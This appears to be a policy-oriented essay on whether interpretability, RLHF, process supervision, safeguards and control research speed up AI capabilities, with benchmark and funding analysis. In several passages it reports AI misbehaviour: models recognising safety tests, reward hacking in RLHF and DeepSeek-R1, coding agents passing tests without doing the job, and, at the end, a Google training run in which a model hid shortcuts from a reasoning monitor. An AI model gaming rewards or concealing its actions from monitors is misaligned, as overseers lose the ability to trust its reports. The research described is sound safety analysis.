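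Large models now use Mamba's successor, Mamba-2. NVIDIA builds its Nemotron 3 models mostly from Mamba-2 layers, with a few attention layers, because attention needs more memory as a text gets longer and Mamba-2 does not (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3*, 2025). *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that the largest of these models, with 550 billion parameters, processes five times as much text per second as other leading open models with similar accuracy, although several other design choices contribute to that speed. The newer models described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) keep the Mamba-2 layers. The developers of the strongest closed models don't disclose their architectures, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar.

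### Would the advance have come anyway?

There are good reasons to think most of it would have. In the table above, the GSS hybrid has a perplexity of 19.8, almost as good as the H3 hybrid's 19.6, even though GSS alone did terribly on the induction head test. Two ordinary attention layers apparently supplied most of what GSS lacked. NVIDIA's models are hybrids too, so the finding about induction heads may add little to the kind of model companies deploy. But this is only one comparison between small models, and it predates Mamba's selection mechanism.

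The recall test was not new either. Arora and colleagues trace associative recall back to work from 1969 and 1982, and Fu and colleagues took their version from a 2016 paper. Olsson and colleagues added a reason to believe that this old test mattered for language models. Part of H3's importance also came from something unrelated to interpretability, a faster algorithm that Fu and colleagues wrote for running state space models on graphics chips. The survey *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025) calls this algorithm a direct ancestor of later ones.

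Researchers could also get a fixed-size memory from linear attention, a 2020 method that replaces the growing record of past tokens with a running summary. It also inspired H3. Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, uses a descendant of linear attention. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 69 layers of this kind and 24 attention layers. Given these alternatives, the work on induction heads probably brought efficient hybrids forward by months at most, though this estimate can't be tested.

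A ministry would also find such a spillover hard to notice. In this case, Anthropic, a private company, did the safety research on induction heads. Fu and colleagues thank the US National Institutes of Health, the National Science Foundation and military research offices for supporting H3. If a ministry had paid for the safety research, the capability gain would have appeared in the results of other funders' grants.

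### Attention sinks

A more recent example involves attention heads, which must divide a fixed total of attention among the tokens they can see. When no earlier token is relevant, most heads put their attention on the first token, which often has no meaning of its own. Researchers call this an attention sink. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) found that the first token received 46.7% of all attention in one of the models tested.

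Qiu and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, compared more than 30 ways of adding a gate to attention. The best one multiplies each head's output $Y$ by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current token's representation $X$:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW).$$

Here $W$ is a set of learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes its input into that range. A head can now output almost nothing when it has no useful information to add. The first token's share of attention fell to 4.8%. In a model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8% to 60.8%. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.95. The gate also made training more stable and added less than 2% to the running time.

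Developers adopted this design quickly. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) report in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* that production models use it, including Kimi K3 in its 24 attention layers. They could not reproduce the gate's effect on sinks in their own models, but those had only about a million parameters.

OpenAI chose a different remedy for its open-weight gpt-oss models, giving each attention head a learned bias that lets it pay no attention to any token. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares this bias to earlier work on attention sinks. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer MiniMax tested a bias of this type but left it out because the first token remained a sink in several heads and perplexity did not clearly improve.

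So knowledge of a model's internals can reach production within a year or two, and the gains can be worth having. But this is weak evidence against funding safety research. Rizwan and colleagues note that the researchers who named attention sinks were trying to make it cheaper to run models on endless streams of text, which is a capability goal. Qiu and colleagues started by noticing that a more complicated design kept most of its advantage when they reduced it to a simple gate, and the effect on sinks only later helped explain why gates work. Capability researchers study the inside of models for their own reasons, and would keep doing so if a ministry stopped funding interpretability.

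### Practical tools and their use in training

It is harder to document how interpretability tools help engineers train models, because a company can fix a training run without publishing anything. The best clues come from research teams that have shifted from explaining whole models to solving particular problems. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes this change in the team he leads at Google DeepMind, and one of its two main examples is work by Anthropic's interpretability team.

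Anthropic had tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior and found none, but the model had learned to recognize the tests. Anthropic's researchers compared its internal activity on a prompt about being in a test with its activity on a prompt about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference while the model ran, the model seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so researchers could learn from the results again. Nanda stresses that this method is simple and that the field's long effort to reverse engineer entire models contributed basically nothing to it.

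His other example is his team's work on sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on this technique and at first measured only how well the features reconstructed the original activity. The team learned more once it tried to use the autoencoders. They were good at suggesting unexpected explanations for a model's behavior, but simpler methods worked better when researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

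The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, such as models that recognize when they are being tested, and looks for a related task it can measure on today's models. Its members can still follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they look for a task that would show whether they have found anything true and useful.

More useful interpretability tools probably contribute more to capabilities on average. The subtraction that stops a model from recognizing tests is a general method, so an engineer could also try it on a model that gives up too early on hard problems. Nanda's team has also been reading transcripts from Google's Gemini 3 during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores. If a researcher found that the model was getting high scores for code that passes the tests without doing the job,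 correcting the scores would address a safety problem and also make the model better at programming. Reinforcement learning from human feedback similarly mixes safety and capability aims.

The gain from such a correction would be limited, however. It improves one company's model, and engineers could often have found the same fault by reading transcripts. A new architecture, by contrast, is available to everyone once it is published. A team that spends less time on how transformers work is also less likely to make another discovery like induction heads. The turn toward practical aims may therefore raise the average spillover while lowering the chance of an exceptional one, which would be a good trade for a mixed program.

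But a public funder may not get this trade-off. Researchers outside Google cannot read Gemini 3's training transcripts without Google's permission. Academics with public grants have less access to frontier training and more reason to publish general findings, so their work is more likely to influence architectures than to fix a particular company's model.

### Should researchers publish what they find?

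H3 set off an argument among people who work on AI safety about whether interpretability research speeds up AI capabilities. The forum post *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* predicted that H3 and Hyena would not speed up AI much, but took them as proof that interpretability can advance capabilities. It argued that researchers should not publish most good interpretability work and should look for less risky ways to share it. It also acknowledged that secrecy would do serious harm, because publication drives scientific progress, and left open whether publishing is worth the risk.

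One commenter replied that researchers had credited interpretability before and that "no real capabilities advances" had come of it, since extra structure in a network rarely keeps its advantage as models grow. This looked reasonable at the time but is harder to defend now that NVIDIA has built a 550-billion-parameter model mostly from Mamba-2 layers, even if interpretability deserves only a small part of the credit. The same commenter acknowledged that a single success could have a very large effect. When another asked which structural ideas had lasted, the answers included attention, skip connections and layer normalization, which are in almost every large language model. Most ideas fail, but a long run of failures is not very reassuring when the few that last are used so widely.

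Another commenter called the field "net-bad", arguing that anyone can use an interpretability finding for either safety or capabilities, and that capabilities will benefit more because they are easier to improve and more people work on them. The commenter wanted researchers to study narrower subjects, above all the values of models, so that any practical use would probably be for safety. An objection in the same discussion was that if there are already many ways to improve capabilities, one more may add little, while a single workable approach to a hard safety problem could add a lot. The logic of this objection seems right to me, and it fits the H3 case well.

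Designers of efficient architectures already had GSS hybrids and linear attention when H3 appeared. Anthropic's evaluators, by contrast, had a test that no longer gave useful results, and a simple interpretability method made it informative again.

Others worry about influence that citations don't record. An engineer who has read about how networks represent concepts may make better design choices for years without citing anything. The H3 case gives this worry some support. NVIDIA credits Mamba-2 to Dao and Gu, and a reader would have to go back through Mamba and H3 to reach the work on induction heads. After a few more generations of models, the connection could be very hard to trace. But citations can also exaggerate influence, as they would if someone gave Olsson and colleagues full credit for a recall test that is decades old. Counting citations is therefore a poor way to measure this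 spillover. Asking engineers which research has changed how they work would be an inexpensive way to learn more.

Interpretability might become dangerous only once it succeeds. Some participants in the forum discussion thought that the field was still far from affecting capabilities, and one pointed out that anyone who doubts its usefulness for safety should also doubt its usefulness for capabilities. If so, a harmless record so far is weak evidence about what would happen after a breakthrough. The commenter who called the field net-bad was especially worried about research that locates optimization algorithms inside networks, which could help safety but might help capabilities much more.

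The cases partly support this view. The effects on capabilities have been modest so far, and researchers' understanding of models is still limited. But even partial understanding has influenced capabilities. Olsson and colleagues could explain only very small models in near-complete detail, yet their findings shaped a new architecture within nine months. A ministry can reasonably fund and publish most interpretability research today, but it should review that policy as the tools improve, and examine most closely the findings that explain why one architecture works better than another.

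## Do alignment training and safeguards speed up AI capabilities?

Interpretability research has influenced capabilities mostly through architectures that other people designed. Alignment training affects capabilities more directly because it changes the model that customers use, so one training run can make that model both safer and a better product. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward behavior that people prefer. Safety researchers did much of the early work on RLHF, and OpenAI later used it to build ChatGPT.

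### How human feedback trains a model

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a three-step method for training AI systems on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. If engineers give a system a rough formula instead, it may find a way to score well without doing what they wanted. This problem, called reward hacking, was one of the team's reasons for the work.

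1. A person watches two clips of the system's behavior, each a second or two long, and picks the better one.

2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip $\sigma$ a score $R(\sigma)$, and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is

$$P = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)}+e^{R(\sigma_2)}}.$$

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred.

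3. The system practices, using the reward model's scores in place of a person's, and its new behavior supplies clips for more comparisons.

The reward model makes this practical, since people have to judge less than 1% of what the system does. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. But people have to keep making comparisons during training. When the researchers collected them only at the start, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so it kept the ball going back and forth indefinitely.

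*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) applied the method to GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had trained only to predict text. When asked in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with more story assignments. The researchers hired about 40 contractors to write good answers to sample requests and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several answers to each request. The researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, and then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. The resulting model, InstructGPT, wrote the frog story when given the same request.

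The contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. They preferred the answers of a 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3's 85% of the time. Turning GPT-3 into that larger InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at the time, spending more on alignment was a more cost-effective way to serve their customers than training larger models.

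*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much more computing the original training would have needed to produce the same improvement. For following instructions, the estimate was more than 3,900 times as much. Imitating the contractors' answers helped more than a 30-fold increase in computing would have, and practicing against the reward model helped more than a further 130-fold increase.

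This figure greatly overstates the gain in general capability. Davidson and colleagues point out that it measures how much people like the answers, which is exactly what the training optimized. It is also high partly because larger models were not much better at following instructions, so a lot of extra computing produced little improvement. On one test of truthfulness and two of summarization, the equivalent gain was more than 130-fold, but on many other language tests there was none. Ouyang and colleagues found that their training made the model worse at some tasks, an effect known as an alignment tax, and they removed most of it by mixing in some of GPT-3's original training. The training apparently made GPT-3's existing knowledge easier to use and added little new knowledge.

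### How much did it hasten AI?

A more usable model can speed up AI development by attracting customers and investors, even if it contains no new knowledge. ChatGPT, a conversational version of this technology, reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch in late 2022.

Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021, defended the research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over about three years and brought powerful AI a few days closer. He thought that training models to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their business. He also argued that withholding it would have led people to underestimate the models for longer, then rush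 to catch up once they noticed.

The first commenter to reply found this confusing so soon after ChatGPT's success. The commenter guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as an extra \$10 billion of investment in capability research, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft. The commenter credited most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF. Christiano answered that RLHF mattered less than the free and convenient chat interface, the improvements in the underlying model, or the public's surprise at how good such models had become.

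Christiano and the commenter disagreed less than it first seemed. The commenter estimated total AI investment in 2023 at \$200 billion to \$500 billion, so \$10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive one to four weeks later. The commenter estimated 8 to 16 weeks, arguing that this money went more directly into building powerful AI and that more companies joined the race.

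Even 16 weeks is less than the 4.8 months of acceleration that the ministry in the worked example could accept, although it is more than the 2.2 months it could accept if safety research has diminishing returns. Both estimates are also for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF was responsible for only part of its effect. But they are personal guesses, and a small RLHF project could accept much less acceleration than the ministry's program, unless the project's research was unusually valuable.

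### Would the method have arrived anyway?

The idea was older than the work at OpenAI. Christiano and colleagues cite research on learning from human ratings that goes back to 2011 and say that they follow the same basic approach as a 2012 paper. They made it work for modern neural networks. Christiano believed that the team led by John Schulman had built ChatGPT. He thought this team would have invented RLHF or something equally good anyway, because Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning.

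The critic objected that Schulman cared about safety too, so his team did not show what people without that motive would have done. No lab focused purely on capabilities had set up its own RLHF before ChatGPT. Anthropic had, but many of its staff came from OpenAI. Christiano's own account also gives the critic some support. He recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he spoke to thought training AI with expensive human judgments was impractical, and he took up RLHF partly to change that.

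OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate good answers and text-davinci-003 with RLHF, which allows a rough comparison of the two methods. Christiano had seen only modest differences between the models, but other participants noted that OpenAI could have changed other parts of the training. The critic later pointed to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". If Microsoft trained Sydney without RLHF, as one observer guessed, its behavior would suggest that imitation is a poor substitute for RLHF. But poor training data could also explain Sydney's behavior.

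Another commenter argued that if RLHF would have arrived anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if not, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters", and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a good answer, but it applies to harms as well as benefits, so a funder that takes credit for bringing a safety method forward by two years can't also treat the method's commercial effect as inevitable.

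Safety researchers probably made RLHF available earlier than it would otherwise have been. This likely sped up frontier capabilities by much less time than it sped up RLHF itself, since a product trained by imitation could have attracted some of the same users and money. A speedup of a few weeks seems more plausible than one of a year.

### What did safety gain?

Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness. On tasks based on a given text, such as summarization, it made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Both models had the same original training, so the immediate effect was a better balance between safety and capability on these measures.

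InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it had no such advantage without that instruction. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT's output was much more toxic than GPT-3's. A model that is better at following instructions is also better at following harmful ones, unless its training or safeguards prevent that.

Christiano put more weight on the research that could follow RLHF. He argued that researchers can't work productively on harder alignment problems, such as supervising an AI that knows more than its human judges, until they have solved the basic ones. Several proposals for supervising stronger systems also use a reward model, as RLHF does. He conceded that most of the follow-up research had not worked well on models like GPT-3, so researchers could have waited for stronger models and studied something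 else in the meantime. That weakens the case for having developed RLHF so early.

RLHF also did not remove the problem it was meant to solve. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a leading reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports reward hacking during training with a reward model for helpfulness. The model learned to score higher while getting worse at difficult reasoning tasks. RLHF gave safety researchers a useful method and a realistic example of how it fails, but not a dependable way to align stronger models.

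### Rewarding each step of reasoning

Process supervision, a later alignment method, also improved performance. It gives a model feedback on each step of its reasoning, because a model that gets credit only for correct final answers may learn to reach them by faulty reasoning.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared two ways of training reward models at OpenAI, using competition mathematics. A version of GPT-4 wrote solutions one step per line, and people labeled each step correct, incorrect or ambiguous, stopping at the first mistake. They produced 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions. One reward model learned from these labels to estimate the probability that each step was right, and multiplied the estimates to score the whole solution. The other learned only from whether final answers were correct.

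For each test problem, GPT-4 then wrote many solutions and each reward model chose the one it scored highest. The chosen solution was correct on 78.2% of 500 problems with process supervision and about 72% with outcome supervision. On recent school and competition exams that GPT-4 could not have seen in training, the figures were 72.9% and 63.8%. The comparison was unfair because the two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated it with smaller models and identical solutions, and process supervision still did better.

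Davidson and colleagues estimate that process supervision improved performance about as much as using eight times the training compute would. Among the smaller models, process supervision raised the success rate by 8 percentage points, while a 200-fold increase in compute had raised it by 20. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, the 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by $200^{8/20}$, or about 8.

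Lightman and colleagues called this a "negative alignment tax" because the method they considered safer also performed better, and they hoped this would make companies more willing to adopt process supervision. They argued that it is safer because it rewards reasoning that people approve of and can follow. But their experiment measured only how often the chosen solution had the right answer. They did not train GPT-4 to reason differently or test whether process supervision makes a model safer. The paper is therefore much better evidence of a capability gain than of a safety gain.

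The capability gain may not have lasted either. DeepSeek tried process supervision early in the development of R1 and abandoned it. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarizes the company's reasons: outside mathematics, it is hard to define a step; it is hard to judge whether a step is correct; and a model that is trained to score well with a step-by-step judge will eventually exploit it. DeepSeek instead used fixed rules that checked the final answer to a mathematics problem or ran the code. R1 matched a version of OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tasks.

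*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that R1 learned to correct its own mistakes with these outcome rewards, and suggests that judging every step might have kept it from learning this. RLHF had a larger role in R1. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek added reward models for helpfulness and safety in the final stage, once the model could reason well.

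Researchers are still developing process supervision. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes versions that label steps automatically, check them with formal proof tools or judge the actions of AI agents, but warns that models can still exploit learned judges. Companies that keep their training secret may also use process supervision, but R1 shows that a leading reasoning model can be trained without it. An eightfold gain on one benchmark was a poor guide to how much the method would speed up AI. The method was also both safer and better at mathematics, but that was not enough to get it adopted.

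### Safeguards and earlier release

Safeguards don't make a model more capable, and they often make it less useful for certain tasks. They can still speed up deployment, because a developer may release a model it would have held back without them. Control research studies how to use a model safely even if its developer doesn't trust it. If this research succeeds, a company may likewise use a model sooner, including for its own research.

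Anthropic's recent models are a clear example of safeguards enabling wider release. The company initially considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release, according to Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026). In April 2026 it gave about 150 organizations a preview (TechSpot, *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*, 2026). It had judged that no existing safeguards were sufficient for wider access, but less than three months later it released a public version, Fable 5, with new ones (Axios, *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, 2026). Customers soon lost access after the US government imposed export controls. Fable 5 returned in July with an additional safeguard, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026).

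In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, "which allows us to make it available to all users". Organizations that do beneficial work in those fields can apply for access to Mythos. When the safeguards flag a request to Fable, a less capable model often answers it, according to Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*.

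In this case, safeguards increased the number of people who could use a model that already existed. That isn't the same as bringing the next model forward. For that to happen, the release has to bring in money or help that the developer uses for capability research. If safeguards bring a release forward by $m$ months, the frontier advances by roughly

$$\Delta t = \frac{f\,(mR+I)}{K}\ \text{years}.$$

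Here $R$ is the extra monthly revenue after the cost of serving customers, $I$ is the new investment the release attracts, $f$ is the share of this money that goes to capability research, and $K$ is the world's yearly spending on that research.

Suppose a release comes six months early, earns an extra \$500 million a month and attracts no new investors, and the developer puts 40% of the money into capability research. With $K$ at \$400 billion, as in the worked example, the frontier advances by about one day. If the release also attracts \$30 billion of investment, the frontier advances by 12 days. If money at a leading lab is also five times as effective as the average, the top of the range Christiano's critic suggested for ChatGPT, it advances by two months. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that investors' reactions matter much more than sales.

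The true effect could be smaller, because some of the customers and investors would otherwise have given their money to another AI company, which would also have spent part of it on capability research. A developer under pressure from competitors might also have released the model without good safeguards, in which case adding them reduces harm without speeding up capabilities. The effect could be larger if developers take more risk when safety becomes easier to achieve.

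A model can also speed up research without earning any revenue. Anthropic recommends Fable 5.2 for machine learning experiments in which a model repeatedly tries changes and measures whether they help, and other AI developers could use it for this too. Control research might have a bigger effect here than public safeguards, because it could let a company use its strongest unreleased model to do much of its research. Control research is responsible for that acceleration only to the extent that the company would have held the model back without it. If the company would have used the model anyway, control research only makes that use safer.

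Earlier deployment can also help safety. Anthropic gives security teams access to abilities that it withholds from the public, which may let them fix weaknesses before attackers can use a similar model. Developers also learn about safety by watching how their models behave in use, as Gan assumes.

The arrival test concerns which abilities the public gets and when. As long as the safeguards hold, an early release of Fable gives the public better help with programming but no help with biological weapons. The danger is that revenue and investment from Fable could bring the next model forward. If that model arrives two months earlier, its safeguards must be ready two months earlier too, and so must those of any competitor that reaches the same level.

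## Can a funder tell safety research from capability research?

OpenAI's work on process supervision counted as safety research, yet its main result was a higher score in mathematics. Funders will often see applicants call a project safety research and promise to improve a safety benchmark, a standard test of a property such as truthfulness. But a more capable model often does better on such a test without any safety work. If a grant raises a model's truthfulness score from 60% to 70%, and the next model would have scored 75% through broader factual knowledge alone, the grant has achieved very little.

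In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the term for presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether deliberately or not. People tend to label work as safety research because a safety team did it, and companies like to look responsible. Researchers also have a reason to describe capability work as safety work when a grantmaker wants to fund safety, so a ministry that sets aside more money for safety should expect more safetywashing.

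### How closely do safety benchmarks track capability?

Ren and colleagues ran the first systematic test of the problem. They collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense, and put all the results on the same scale. Principal component analysis then gave them the weights $w_j$ that spread the models out the most. The capability score of model $i$ is

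$$c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{12} w_j B_{ij},$$

where $B_{ij}$ is its standardized result on benchmark $j$. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the results. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters scored −7.56, for example, and Llama-3 70B scored 4.58.

Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, scoring every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model. They then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. They treated anything below 0.40 as low. For comparison, the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 0.82, and two capability benchmarks had a correlation of 0.68 on average.

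| Intended subject | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Supervising AI on hard questions | QuALITY | 0.89 |
| Supervising AI on hard questions | GPQA | 0.78 |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 0.82 |
| Robustness to tricky text | ANLI | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 0.81 |
| Alignment with human preferences | MT-Bench | 0.79 |
| Alignment with human preferences | Chatbot Arena | 0.62 |
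| Fair decisions | Discrim-Eval | 0.33 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Three kinds of attack | −0.28 to −0.43 |
| Ethical behavior in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −0.50 |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP | −0.81 to −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked model capability. Comparing scores with the compute used to train each model gave similar results, with a correlation of 0.83 for TruthfulQA.

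A benchmark's subject was a poor guide to how strongly its scores correlated with capability. ANLI and the jailbreak tests both measure robustness, and the same arguments for funding robustness research apply to both, but only scores on ANLI rose with capability. AdvGLUE tests robustness by adding typos and misleading sentences to an ordinary language test, but its scores correlated with capability about as strongly as the ordinary test's did (0.66 compared with 0.62).

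The choice of formula can matter as much as the subject. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of this, the Brier score, is the sum of two terms:

$$E\big[(p-c)^2\big] + E\big[p(1-p)\big],$$

where $c$ is the model's confidence and $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Only the first term measures calibration. Consider a model that is always 95% confident and right 95% of the time, and another that is always 60% confident and right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their scores are 0.0475 and 0.24, and lower is better. Across real language models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure based on the first term alone had a correlation of 0.20.

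Ren and colleagues point out that a low or negative correlation with general capabilities doesn't make a safety benchmark good. A weak model does well on WMDP, which tests for hazardous knowledge, because it answers few questions correctly on any subject. A ministry that looked only at WMDP could improve its results by funding less capable models.

### Have newer tests changed the picture?

Safety benchmarks still overlap with capability. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 39 safety benchmarks and 17 capability benchmarks. Model rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same subject. For privacy and unsafe behavior the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to do worse. The main findings held for models released before October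 2024 and for later ones.

One example is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias result that companies report for new models.

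They also found that a test's format predicted agreement between benchmarks better than its subject did. Two tests that use an AI judge may give similar rankings mostly because of the judge.

Some newer benchmarks separate safety from capability. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty by putting a model under pressure to give a false answer, then asking it about the same fact in neutral terms. It counts the answer given under pressure as a lie if it contradicts the neutral answer, whether or not the neutral answer is correct. Across 27 models, training computation had a correlation of 0.87 with factual accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents tend to take dangerous actions, reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of general ability.

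However, these correlations can change with the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han et al., 2026) combined two knowledge tests into a capability measure and compared it with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 for 21 models and −0.16 for 40. For resistance to jailbreaks, it was 0.08 for 21 models and 0.34 for 41. Chance could explain both changes. The correlation between a knowledge test and one measure of how well models recognize harmless behavior by agents was 0.85 for the first nine models and 0.16 for 20.

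Wang and colleagues also found benchmark flaws unrelated to capability. On R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and decides whether each record is unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, higher than five of the 21 models did. AgentHarm tests whether agents will carry out harmful tasks, but it counts an agent that tries and fails as safe. Of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B had the highest AgentHarm safety score but was close to the bottom on a science test.

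Safety also has more than one dimension. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) examines 134 models on eight safety benchmarks and finds three separate factors. One is how strictly a model refuses requests, and it is almost unrelated to the factor that includes TruthfulQA. A funder therefore can't rely on one overall safety score or on a permanent list of good benchmarks. Applicants should name the behavior they want to change and show how their measure of it relates to capability in current models.

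### Screening proposals with a rule

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) tried to use a written rule to keep capability research out of a safety program. Its 2023 call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, offered \$20 million over two years and was run with the private funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call excluded research that increases safety "primarily as a downstream effect of improving standard system performance metrics", such as accuracy on standard tasks. Applicants also had to explain in plain English what safety meant for their system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and plan how to check it.

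1. A hospital team wants to train a larger model on more X-rays, because a model that misses fewer tumors is safer for patients. This is clearly out, since the whole benefit comes from better accuracy.

2. An interpretability team wants to find the internal signals that appear when a coding agent writes code that passes the tests without doing the job, and then correct them. The agent would cheat less and also finish more programming tasks. Here the better performance follows from the safety work, so the proposal probably passes. NSF even invited methods for improving performance by changing a system's internal logic. But the technique could turn out to be an excellent way to build coding agents. The rule covers how a safety gain comes about and puts no limit on the capability gain that comes with it.

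3. Another team wants to train an assistant that helps people judge answers they can't check themselves. If the team measures success by accuracy on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, a reviewer should reject the proposal. If it plants subtle errors in another model's answers and counts how many of them people catch with the assistant's help, the proposal passes. The team might build the same assistant either way, with the same spillover.

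The third case suggests that the rule affects what researchers measure more than what they build. The change in measurement is still useful, because the second measure would show whether the assistant helps people supervise AI.

NSF also excluded research on securing systems against adversaries, perhaps to leave it to other programs. *Safetywashing* found that resistance to jailbreaks was one of the properties that did not rise with capability, so the call ruled out some work that is relatively easy to tell apart from capability research.

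NSF announced 11 awards worth \$10.9 million, or about \$1 million each. Most deal with physical or autonomous systems. Researchers at Princeton are developing a monitor that can step in when a robot is about to do something unsafe, and a team at Virginia Tech and Berkeley is stress testing AI for power systems. Only two projects are mainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and the other at UCLA and the University of Illinois.

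All of these awards seem to fit the rule, but some could have commercial spillovers. A University of Virginia project looks for rare situations in which self-driving software fails and then improves the software, which could put these cars on the road sooner. This probably does little to advance the general-purpose models behind the most serious risks. The awards seem to have little spillover partly because of their subjects, and for the same reason developers are unlikely to learn much from most of them about controlling a frontier model.

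The announcement lists only the winners, not the rejected proposals, so it can't show whether the rule changed what NSF funded. A funder could find out by having two panels review the same applications, with only one panel applying the rule. It could also follow up on projects that narrowly passed or failed the rule, to see whether passing or failing predicted their effects on capability.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) instead sorted research by topic. Open Philanthropy expected to spend about \$40 million across 21 areas, marking some as favorites and setting a higher bar for others. The higher bar applied to the design of more transparent architectures, where a funder worried about another H3 should also be most careful. Topics are easy for applicants to understand, but they are too broad to be the only screen. In *Safetywashing*, machine ethics included both ETHICS,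 which had a correlation of 0.82 with capabilities, and MACHIAVELLI, which had a correlation of −0.50.

### When the score improves and the behavior doesn't

A measure can pass every test of its relation to capability and still mislead. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and Cheng (2026) quotes it in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

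During training, the model used terms related to shortcuts 61% less often in its reasoning, so anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a great improvement. But features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

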